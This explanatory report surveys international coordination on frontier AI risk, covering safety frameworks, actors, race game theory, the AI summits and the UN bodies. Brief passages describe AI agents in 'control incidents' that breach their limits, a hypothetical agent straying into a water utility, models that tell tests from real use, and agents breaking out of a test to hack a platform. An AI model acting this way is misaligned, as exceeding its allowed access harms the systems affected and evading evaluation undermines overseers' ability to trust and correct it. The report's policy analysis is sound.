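# Government and International Coordination on Frontier AI Risk

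## What governments try to coordinate, and who does it

International coordination on frontier AI risk is the work governments do together to prevent, detect and respond to serious harm from frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents built on them. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, from summarising a report to writing software. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools, for example to run code or use websites. In this field, a developer is a company that trains frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, or DeepSeek and Z.ai in China.

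The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a Chinese-led report with contributors from several other countries, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for model size or training compute. Under its definition, the boundary also shifts with the tools and permissions people give a system. For example, a model is more dangerous as an agent with access to a company's passwords than in a chat window.

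At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, governments singled out misuse, cybersecurity and control as risks that arise at the frontier, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Catastrophic misuse means using a model to cause mass harm, and the standard example is a biological or chemical weapon. Models can already supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. The tests did not show that the models would provide that help, and nobody has measured well how much the difficulty of getting materials still hinders people who try to build one.

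The evidence is more direct for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they report that criminals and state-associated groups use general-purpose AI in their operations. Defenders use the same tools, and it is unclear which side gains more.

Loss of control, the third risk, means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. Based on evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that time lacked the abilities for this. Smaller events, called control incidents, have happened since. In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that breach the limits set for it, although neither its operator nor an attacker told it to. After a run of these incidents in 2026, the US signals intelligence agency, the NSA (2026), and other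 US bodies jointly issued guidance on them. Its examples include agents moving sensitive data out of a system or exploiting a flaw to get into one.

Not everyone ranks these risks the same way. The World Internet Conference report puts fraud, false information and failures in critical systems first, as harms that are already occurring, and treats loss of control as potentially grave but poorly understood. Two delegations that agree to discuss "AI risk" may therefore have different risks in mind.

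### Three things to coordinate

Governments can coordinate safety frameworks, risk findings or incident response. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, the level at which it acts (the capability threshold), and what it then does. Risk findings are what people learn about a model's dangers, mostly from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Incident response is confirming, containing, investigating and recovering from an incident.

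A hypothetical case shows how the three connect. Suppose an American developer is testing a model before release. Running as an agent, the model finds a previously unknown flaw in a controller that water utilities use in forty countries, and writes a working attack on it. Nobody outside the company knows about the flaw or the attack.

The developer first checks its safety framework, which sets a threshold for models that can attack critical infrastructure without expert help. This model has crossed it, so the company delays the release and adds safeguards. A competitor in a second country gets the same result from its own model but releases on schedule, because its framework sets the threshold at attacks on several targets at once. Work on compatible frameworks is meant to address this mismatch. The two companies need not adopt the same text, but readers should be able to tell what a result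 under one framework would mean under the other, and similar dangers should lead to similar precautions.

The American developer reports the finding to its national AI institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and the institute reproduces the attack. Forty governments would want this information, but a criminal would want it just as much. The finding is an information hazard, meaning true information that can help someone cause harm once it spreads. The institute therefore uses a trusted channel, an agreed route for passing sensitive findings to named recipients under rules on use and onward sharing. It might tell all its partners that models have reached this level of skill, tell the countries with exposed utilities which controller to watch, and give details of the flaw only to the manufacturer. Once the second country's government hears, it can examine the model already on sale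 there.

While some utilities have yet to install the repair, an agent running on the competitor's model starts a routine check of a client's network for weaknesses. It strays outside that network and uses the same flaw to enter a water utility's systems in a third country. The utility's engineers see strange commands but have no reason to suspect an AI agent. Someone must notify them and their government, stop the agent, preserve its logs and find out whether other copies have done the same. The logs are in one country, the affected controller is in another, and the test report that explains the attack is in the United States. If an engineer cuts the connection by chance before anything changes, the event is a near miss, meaning it did no harm but could foreseeably have done so. Investigators could learn almost as much from a near miss as from a harmful incident if somebody reports it.

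The investigation then gives the competitor and its regulator a reason to go back and lower the threshold. Each kind of coordination makes the others more useful. A foreign official learns little from a warning that a model "crossed the cyber threshold" without knowing where the threshold lies. Responders who never received the finding begin with nothing, and developers do not learn whether they set their thresholds in the right place if their incidents go unreported. Governments can still pursue one kind without the others. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents without first making their safety rules compatible.

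Incident reporting is weak within countries as well as between them. The World Internet Conference paper examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in emergency response and in the exchange of risk information across borders. The paper used public documents up to 31 August 2026, so its count leaves out confidential arrangements and the agreements and guidance of that autumn.

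### The actors

| Actor | What it does |
|---|---|
| Developers | Train the models, write their own safety frameworks and hold most of the evidence |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Tests advanced AI for the British government and develops testing methods |
| US centre at NIST, the federal standards agency (now CAISSI, before that CAISI, originally the US AI Safety Institute) | Tests models for the US government and makes voluntary agreements with developers |
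| EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, as part of the European Commission |
| The Network (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) | Brings national AI institutes together to improve and compare evaluations |
| United Nations | Convenes a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue among governments |
| China's bodies | The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates, the committee TC260 writes standards, and the association CnAISDA links research institutions |

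Documents from different years use different names for the American office. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". By 20 October 2026, when the NSA announced the joint incident guidance, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" (SI) usually means AI far beyond human ability, but since September 2026 the Trump administration has officially used it for AI of any kind. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the label as part of an effort to change how the public sees the technology.

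According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assesses foreign systems for backdoors. It also represents the United States abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Foreign institutes that want to test models with the centre would therefore be working with an office whose job includes resisting some of the rules their own governments may write.

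These institutes meet through the Network, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The Network focuses on measurement, specifically how to choose a test, how to draw out a model's best performance, and how to make two laboratories' results comparable.

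China also has no single obvious counterpart to the British or American institute. Sheehan explains in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the CAC has written and enforced most of the country's binding AI rules, and that TC260 works under it. But when the United States and China held talks on AI in 2024, the foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) comes closest to an institute, and *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) treats it as one. It is a network of existing bodies, several of which were already evaluating models. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* lists Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory among its members.

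Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* counts at least nine US departments, agencies and offices with some part in governing frontier AI, but none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release. It reports that China also lacks an evaluator with clear powers. An official in either government who receives an urgent warning may have to work out who should handle it.

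The UN's two bodies include far more countries but are much less involved in testing. The United Nations (2026) describes its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity; they published a preliminary report in July 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all governments, held its first session in Geneva the same month, and the United Nations (2026) has scheduled the next for New York in May 2027. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the Panel, so when the report and the Panel agree, their conclusions are not fully independent.

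### Where the evidence is and where the harm falls

Developers know what data went into a model, which safety problems came up in training and how the model did on internal tests. They keep much of this to themselves. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, including intellectual property and security, but it can also hide bad practice. The leading companies also run internal models more capable than anything they sell, so an outsider who tests only public products is testing an earlier stage of the technology.

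Outsiders cannot avoid this by building their own models. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. Few organisations can afford that, and most of them are in the United States or China. Bengio and colleagues reproduce figures showing that the United States produced 64.5% of the "notable" models of 2024 and China 24.2%. "Notable" is a loose category that includes models with many users or many citations, and the concentration is probably greater among frontier models.

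Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, narrow the gap somewhat. NIST lists American assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both Chinese open-weight models, and another country's institute could run its own tests on the same files. The files do not include the training data, the developer's own test records or the logs of what agents did on its servers. Investigators in the invented water case would need those logs most.

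Harm is more widely spread. Hospitals, banks and public agencies in many countries rely on the same few models, and a fault in one model can affect every application that depends on it. An AI agent with an internet connection can reach computers almost anywhere. A government may have no authority over the developer whose model harmed its citizens, and the government that does have authority may have little reason to act quickly if none of its own citizens were harmed.

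### Law, promise and choice

What a government can find out, and what it can make anyone do, depends on the kind of arrangement behind the request.

Binding law creates duties that a public authority or a court can enforce. Examples include the EU's AI Act and the CAC's regulations on generative AI and deepfakes. Officials acting under such laws can demand documents and penalise companies that withhold them, though usually only companies that do business in their market. The equivalent between states is a treaty.

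A political commitment is a public promise by a government, often to another government, that no court will enforce. A government that breaks it loses reputation and goodwill. The US–China incident channel is based on such a promise. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that both sides announced the channel on 26 September 2026 after a summit in Washington, with a dialogue on AI to follow in November. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports both points.

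A voluntary practice is one that a company or agency chooses to follow and may stop following. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord on such practices. The companies are to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but it is legally voluntary. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The US incident guidance of October 2026 is also voluntary. In it, the agencies set out ten practices and "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt them.

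Some arrangements mix these types. Developers may choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, but the Act applies to them either way. A legislature can also make a voluntary practice mandatory by writing it into law. Bengio and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it.

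Governments can coordinate on AI risk without legally binding rules. British and American institutes have tested models together without any law requiring developers to take part. Both heads of state backed the US–China channel when their governments announced it, but Wu noted that the Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details.

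## Why countries gain from coordinating and why they still hold back

When a government makes its developers test for longer, delay a release or pay for better safeguards, its own country bears the cost. Other countries get much of the benefit, because the harm prevented could have fallen on any of them. A government with looser rules avoids that cost and may help its developers gain ground on foreign competitors, while people elsewhere bear much of the added risk. So governments that all want fewer incidents can still end up with weaker safety rules than any of them would like.

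Political scientists know the pattern from arms races. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, notes that Robert Jervis described two forms of it in 1978. The two forms need different remedies. In the first, each state gains by arming whatever the others do, and no higher authority can enforce an agreement to stop. In the second, a state prefers restraint as long as it expects the others to show restraint too.

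### A game with two countries

An example with invented numbers shows when one form becomes the other. Two countries each choose strict or lax safety rules for their developers. Strict rules lower a country's payoff by 3. If only one country is lax, it gains 4 in markets and influence, and its strict rival loses 4. The probability of a serious incident is 5% if both are strict, 30% if one is lax and 35% if both are lax. An incident lowers each country's payoff by D, wherever it starts.

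A country's expected payoff is its gains minus its costs, minus the probability of an incident times D.

| Choices | Payoff | If D = 20 | If D = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | −3 − 0.05D | −4 each | −5 each |
| Lax, with a strict rival | 4 − 0.30D | −2 | −8 |
| Strict, with a lax rival | −3 − 4 − 0.30D | −13 | −19 |
| Both lax | −0.35D | −7 each | −14 each |

When D is 20, a country does better with lax rules whether its rival is strict (−2 against −4) or lax (−7 against −13). Both countries therefore choose lax rules and get −7, although both would get −4 with strict rules. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When D is 40, a country does better to be strict if its rival is strict (−5 against −8), but lax if its rival is lax (−14 against −19). Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, one where both countries are strict and one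 where both are lax, and both countries prefer the first.

Choosing strict rules over lax ones always lowers a country's payoff by 7, with 3 from the rules themselves and 4 from a worse position in the competition. If the rival is strict, the country's own strictness cuts the probability of an incident from 30% to 5%, which is worthwhile if 0.25D exceeds 7, or D exceeds 28. If the rival is lax, the probability falls only from 35% to 30%, so D has to exceed 140. Between these two switching points the countries are in an assurance game, and above 140 each would be strict regardless of the other. Below D = 10, two lax countries do better than two strict ones, so they have no reason to coordinate.

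Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, a US research organisation, model a similar game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each can keep to a baseline pace or accelerate by sacrificing safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm c. A country that stays cautious while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and an assurance game when it is smaller. For example, if the cautious country would still win three times in ten and first place is worth 50 more than second, a country gains 10 by accelerating alone, before counting the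 shared harm, so a harm below 10 will not deter it. One reckless country creates as much danger as two in this model, so a country never gains by staying cautious against a reckless rival, and there is no equivalent of the 140 mark.

Much of the argument over international AI policy is about which of these games governments are playing. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, since states that put survival first should fear the race itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), also dispute the assumption, made by supporters of racing, that states face a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wrote in 2024 that any arms control deal would be unstable because a country could break out of it too easily and gain too much. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes this passage and replies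 that the race becomes an assurance game once losing control of AI is likely enough or bad enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is bleaker, finding that players race however large the shared catastrophe, because they lose so much by coming second.

### What each tool changes

Nobody knows the true value of D, so governments act on their estimates of it. If both countries estimate it at 20 and joint testing persuades them that it is 40, the dilemma becomes an assurance game even before they sign an agreement. Persuading only one country is not enough. If the first believes D is 40 while the second still believes it is 20, the second stays lax, and the first then does better by being lax too. Countries therefore have a reason to share findings as well as collect them. Findings can also lower the estimate, and a credible discovery that D is only 15 would make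 cutting corners more attractive.

In the assurance game, communication can be enough to get both countries to adopt strict rules. At D = 40, a country does better with strict rules if it sees at least a 62.5% chance that its rival will be strict too. At D = 100, a 10% chance is enough. Once two governments believe each other's promises to be strict, neither gains by breaking its own. Establishing that trust is harder, because a country that meant to stay lax would still want a strict rival (a payoff of −8 instead of −14) and so would make the same promise. Abraham and colleagues therefore consider verification important even in this game.

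In the dilemma, a promise to stay strict does not hold even if the other side believes it, because at D = 20 a country gains 2 by going lax while its rival stays strict. A penalty above 2 removes the temptation, or above 4 if inspectors catch only half of all breaches. No world government exists to impose this penalty, but the two countries can penalise each other, for example by closing markets or by going lax in return. Suppose they face the same choice every year and a breach ends cooperation for good. A country that breaks the agreement gets −2 in the first year and −7 in every later year, compared with −4 every year if it stays strict. Staying strict is the better choice if the country gives next year's result at least 40% of the weight it gives this year's. If the breach stays hidden for a second year, the required weight rises to 63%, so the speed of detection matters as well as the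 size of the penalty.

Incident response lowers D itself, which can backfire. If better incident response cut D from 40 to 25, the countries would be back in a dilemma. Both might then relax their rules and end up with −8.75, worse than the −5 they had with strict rules and poor incident response. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found a related effect in a more elaborate model of states deploying risky technology. Making a technology somewhat safer can lead states to use more dangerous versions of it, although beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce overall risk.

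### Who is ahead, and who knows it

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model that accounts for who is ahead, which the two-country game ignores. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward rivals. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

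Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing its safety level alone, and did this for three states of knowledge. For two teams and µ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% |

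A team that doesn't know where any team stands in the race can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, so it has little reason to do it. When every team knows where all the teams stand, the leader can still win with a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, it picks a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% risk of disaster. Extra teams usually raise the risk. With five teams and full enmity, it is 60% even if no team knows where any of them stands.

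Even in this model, more information does not always increase the danger. When µ and e are both 0.5, the risk is 67% if all capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, narrowed the result further by adding luck, so that the highest score no longer always wins. The more likely a small lead is to win the race, the more "decisive" the race is. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In less decisive races, cutting corners on safety gives a team too little advantage, and rivals who discover a wide gap between them compete less.

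The historical examples from Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race can speed up both when a country is unsure of its rival's progress and when it knows the rival is close. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States built its own quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, was public proof that a rival was close, and it made the United States hurry its own satellite. The paper offers one case for each of four combinations of gap and secrecy, which illustrates the theory but hardly tests it.

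Players in both of these models choose their safety levels once and cannot respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms watch each other and stop at any time, so one firm's decision to stop may give its rival reason to stop too. If both firms are rational and see each other's choices instantly, both stop by a definite point. If they learn of a stop too slowly, both may race until disaster. When trust between them is moderate, learning faster can also do harm, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

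*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Danger begins when the leading AI gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. If the danger is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, restraint is stable and constant racing is not. In between, either can last. With one set of profit figures, the boundaries between these ranges are 0.5 and 1 on the paper's scale of danger when safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development, and 0.1 and 0.2 when it moves at nine-tenths of that speed. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that can hide a new model for longer can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In part of the middle range, restraint survives only if that delay is short enough. This matters in practice because developers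 already run unreleased models.

These models reach different conclusions largely because they cover different kinds of information. Learning exactly how close a rival is can prompt a country to speed up, whereas evidence that the rival has kept its word lets restraint continue. A trusted channel can be designed with that difference in mind.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. It assumes that a state which wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. In its model of two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little luck, a joint pause is stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above 8.9 times, each state would pause even if the other raced. These two thresholds correspond to 28 and 140 in the two-country game. When one state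 is ahead, it may be willing to pause while the other keeps racing, so an agreement has to offer the state that is behind something in return. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

### Objections to coordinating

Governments answer to their own citizens, who may weigh AI's benefits and dangers differently from people abroad. A country short of doctors might reasonably accept more risk to get medical AI sooner. A common rule would override that choice, and a mistake in it would affect every country at once, whereas separate rules let governments learn from each other's errors. The US government opposes global AI rules. But a country that keeps full control of its laws still cannot control the risk it faces from others, and in the game, a strict country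 with a lax rival gets the worst payoff. States have also accepted limits without handing over control. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) describes how the Baruch Plan, a proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, failed after 1945, but test-ban and non-proliferation agreements followed.

Free riding grows with the number of countries. A small state gets nearly the full benefit of other countries' testing whether or not it contributes. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races become more dangerous when the eventual loser's conduct also affects safety, because each side then carries less of the responsibility and invests less in safety. The problem is smaller than it appears for frontier AI because most free riders have no frontier developers, so their laxness adds little danger. An agreement between the few countries that do have them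 would capture most of the benefit. Members could also share test results only with countries that contribute. Withholding warnings would be harder to defend, since the people left exposed did not choose their government's policy.

Many opponents of coordination worry that it will help a rival catch up, and the theory gives them some support. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when all capabilities are public and enmity is 1, a leader whose lead shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3 halves its safety level. Stafford and colleagues found that the effect depends on how hostile the two sides are and how capable the laggard is. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard avoids the risky technology unless it catches up, so helping it adds danger. A capable and hostile laggard takes the risk because it is behind, so the danger falls when it catches up. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA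 Solution* builds on this with a bargain in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous line of work in return, without an outside enforcer. When the rewards for leading are high, though, the bargain works only for certain sizes of gap.

Governments may also care more about their lead than about their absolute safety. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. A similar adjustment to the two-country game subtracts ψ times the rival's payoff from a country's own. With ψ at 0.5, the disaster size at which restraint becomes the better choice rises from D = 28 to D = 72. With ψ at 1, no disaster is large enough to make restraint the better choice, because a loss that hits both countries equally cancels out.

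That last case describes a government that would not mind ruin as long as its rival suffered equally, and few governments behave like that. Weaker rivalry is plausible, especially between the United States and China, and it can spoil an agreement that would otherwise work. Agreements are easier to sustain when the winner stands to gain less. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, if the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the threshold for a stable pause falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. Governments might reduce the winner's advantage by sharing the economic benefits of AI.

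Some opponents argue that competition produces safety without government coordination. Customers leave companies whose products fail, and in the D = 20 game a market that punished laxness by more than 2 would have the same effect as a treaty. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, profit-seeking firms can also restrain themselves if the danger to their own business is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention might mainly protect established companies. A related argument is that the more careful country should win, so slowing it down is itself unsafe. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Roussel and colleagues quote, wrote that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

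The market argument works best for faults that buyers notice. Buyers are less likely to punish a developer for a small chance of disaster or for harm to strangers abroad. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies a repeated race in which the unsafe choice earns more points each round but builds up the risk of disaster. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so the unsafe pair does worse once the risk passes about 13%. The unsafe choice still stays tempting in each round, and the main finding is that falling behind drives players to take it.

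In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Executives may have commercial reasons to want slower rivals, but these answers fit an assurance problem, in which each developer would slow down if it were sure the others would too, better than they fit a market that already produces enough caution.

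The argument that the careful country should win also assumes that the other one is careless. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Schmidt Sciences, which funds his work, that China has a remarkable safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power. That record suggests that a government should look for evidence before assuming its rival is lax, though it does not prove that China's AI developers are careful. In the assurance game, the assumption that a rival is lax is enough on its own to make both sides lax.

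### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each country as a single decision-maker, but several developers compete within both the United States and China, agencies disagree, and elections reward results that arrive before the next vote. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such pressures can lead a government away from its long-term interest. Abraham and colleagues add that countries may read the same evidence differently or have different goals. The United States may care more about building the leading AI systems and China about putting them to wide use. A lead in development would then be worth less to China than it is in these models.

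The race models also tend to end with one decisive event, whereas the incidents of 2026 were smaller and left time to learn. Abraham and colleagues note that minor accidents might turn the public against AI and slow the country that rushed, which would make rushing less attractive than it is in the models.

A government also cannot look up its own D or the probabilities that go with it. The switching points depend on every other number in the model too. If countries shared testing methods and strict rules reduced each country's payoff by 1 instead of 3, the dilemma would end at D = 20 instead of 28. Nearly all of this theory concerns measures that slow a country down. Telling another government about a dangerous flaw, or answering its call during an incident, is far less burdensome and need not weaken a country's competitive position, so two countries facing a dilemma over strict rules may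 still both gain from a warning channel.

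## What summits and United Nations bodies have produced

Governments have discussed frontier AI at a series of summits that began in 2023 and at the United Nations. Each summit had a different host, which set the agenda and chose the guests, while the UN discussions are open to every member state. Neither setting has produced a binding international rule on frontier AI, but some of the promises made in them were specific enough to check.

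### Four summits

The United Kingdom hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm, whether by accident or by design, and promised to study the risks together and keep meeting. On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, agreed with leading developers that governments should help test new models before and after release. Much of this happened. The summits continued, an international scientific report was published, and the British and American governments set up institutes that test models. But the declaration does not limit what developers may build or release, so a government could allow a dangerous release without breaking it.

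South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit, in Seoul, in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and a statement of intent on safety science, which led to the founding of the Network that November. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement. China took part in the ministers' talks but did not sign. The ministers agreed to work out the level at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without extra safeguards, the most testable task set at any of the summits. Their examples of such capabilities included helping people make chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. They wanted proposals in time for the next summit, but that summit ended without a common threshold. Sixteen companies also promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.

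France held the third summit in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair. It dropped "safety" from the title in favour of "AI Action Summit" and widened the agenda to jobs, energy use, public-interest AI and access for poorer countries. About sixty countries and organisations, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which contained little about frontier risks. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Vice President JD Vance's speech suggested that the United States objected for very different reasons. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity.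 Its most tangible product was Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI that started with $400 million in commitments.

India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, in February 2026, was the largest of the four. Nearly ninety countries and organisations endorsed its declaration, including China and, this time, the United States and the United Kingdom. Most of the text is about spreading the benefits of AI. Its safety measures are voluntary and include the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks. Developers separately promised to publish aggregate data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. Although the United States endorsed the declaration, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the country still totally rejected global governance of AI. Switzerland is to host the next summit in 2027.

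Between Bletchley and New Delhi the number of signatories roughly tripled, while the promises about frontier risk became vaguer. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 explains part of the vagueness. The inclusion of more countries explains more of it, because a country with no frontier developer has no model to delay or test, and its government often worries more about getting access to the technology than about slowing it. Those concerns are reasonable, but a declaration that addresses all of them leaves little room for risk thresholds.

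### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, which came out of the Bletchley summit, has lasted better than the summit declarations. Governments at Bletchley asked for a review of the state of the science, and the United Kingdom commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair it. Independent researchers write the report, with a secretariat at UK AISI. About 30 countries, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominate members of an advisory panel who comment on the drafts, but Bengio and the writers have the final say.

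Governments can therefore object to a passage but cannot remove it. By contrast, member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, approve each summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio's arrangement is faster and protects findings that governments may dislike, but a government that never approved the text can easily disown it. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition.

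An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025, before the Paris summit. The field was changing too fast for a yearly report, so Yoshua Bengio's team added two shorter updates, one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards and risk management in November. The second full edition followed in February 2026.

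Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that the frameworks differ in the risks they cover and how they set thresholds. They recommend several layers of safeguards because each one can fail. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. This gap is harder to close now that some models can tell a test from real use. Policymakers therefore risk entrenching measures that do not work if they act before the evidence is clear, but harm may occur while they wait for proof.

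The report is less useful on incidents. Bengio and colleagues treat incident reporting as one part of risk management and cite recorded harms such as deepfake fraud, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Their evidence also predates the AI agent incidents that drove the diplomacy of 2026.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and limited both to non-military uses. The Secretary-General picked the Panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

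The Panel is to publish a yearly summary that informs policy without recommending any. It covers AI's opportunities and social effects as well as its dangers, which makes its scope wider than that of Bengio's other report, and its members come from more of the world. It can also publish more than once a year. As the General Assembly opened in September 2026, the Panel released a brief on AI agents that described how agents built by OpenAI had broken out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

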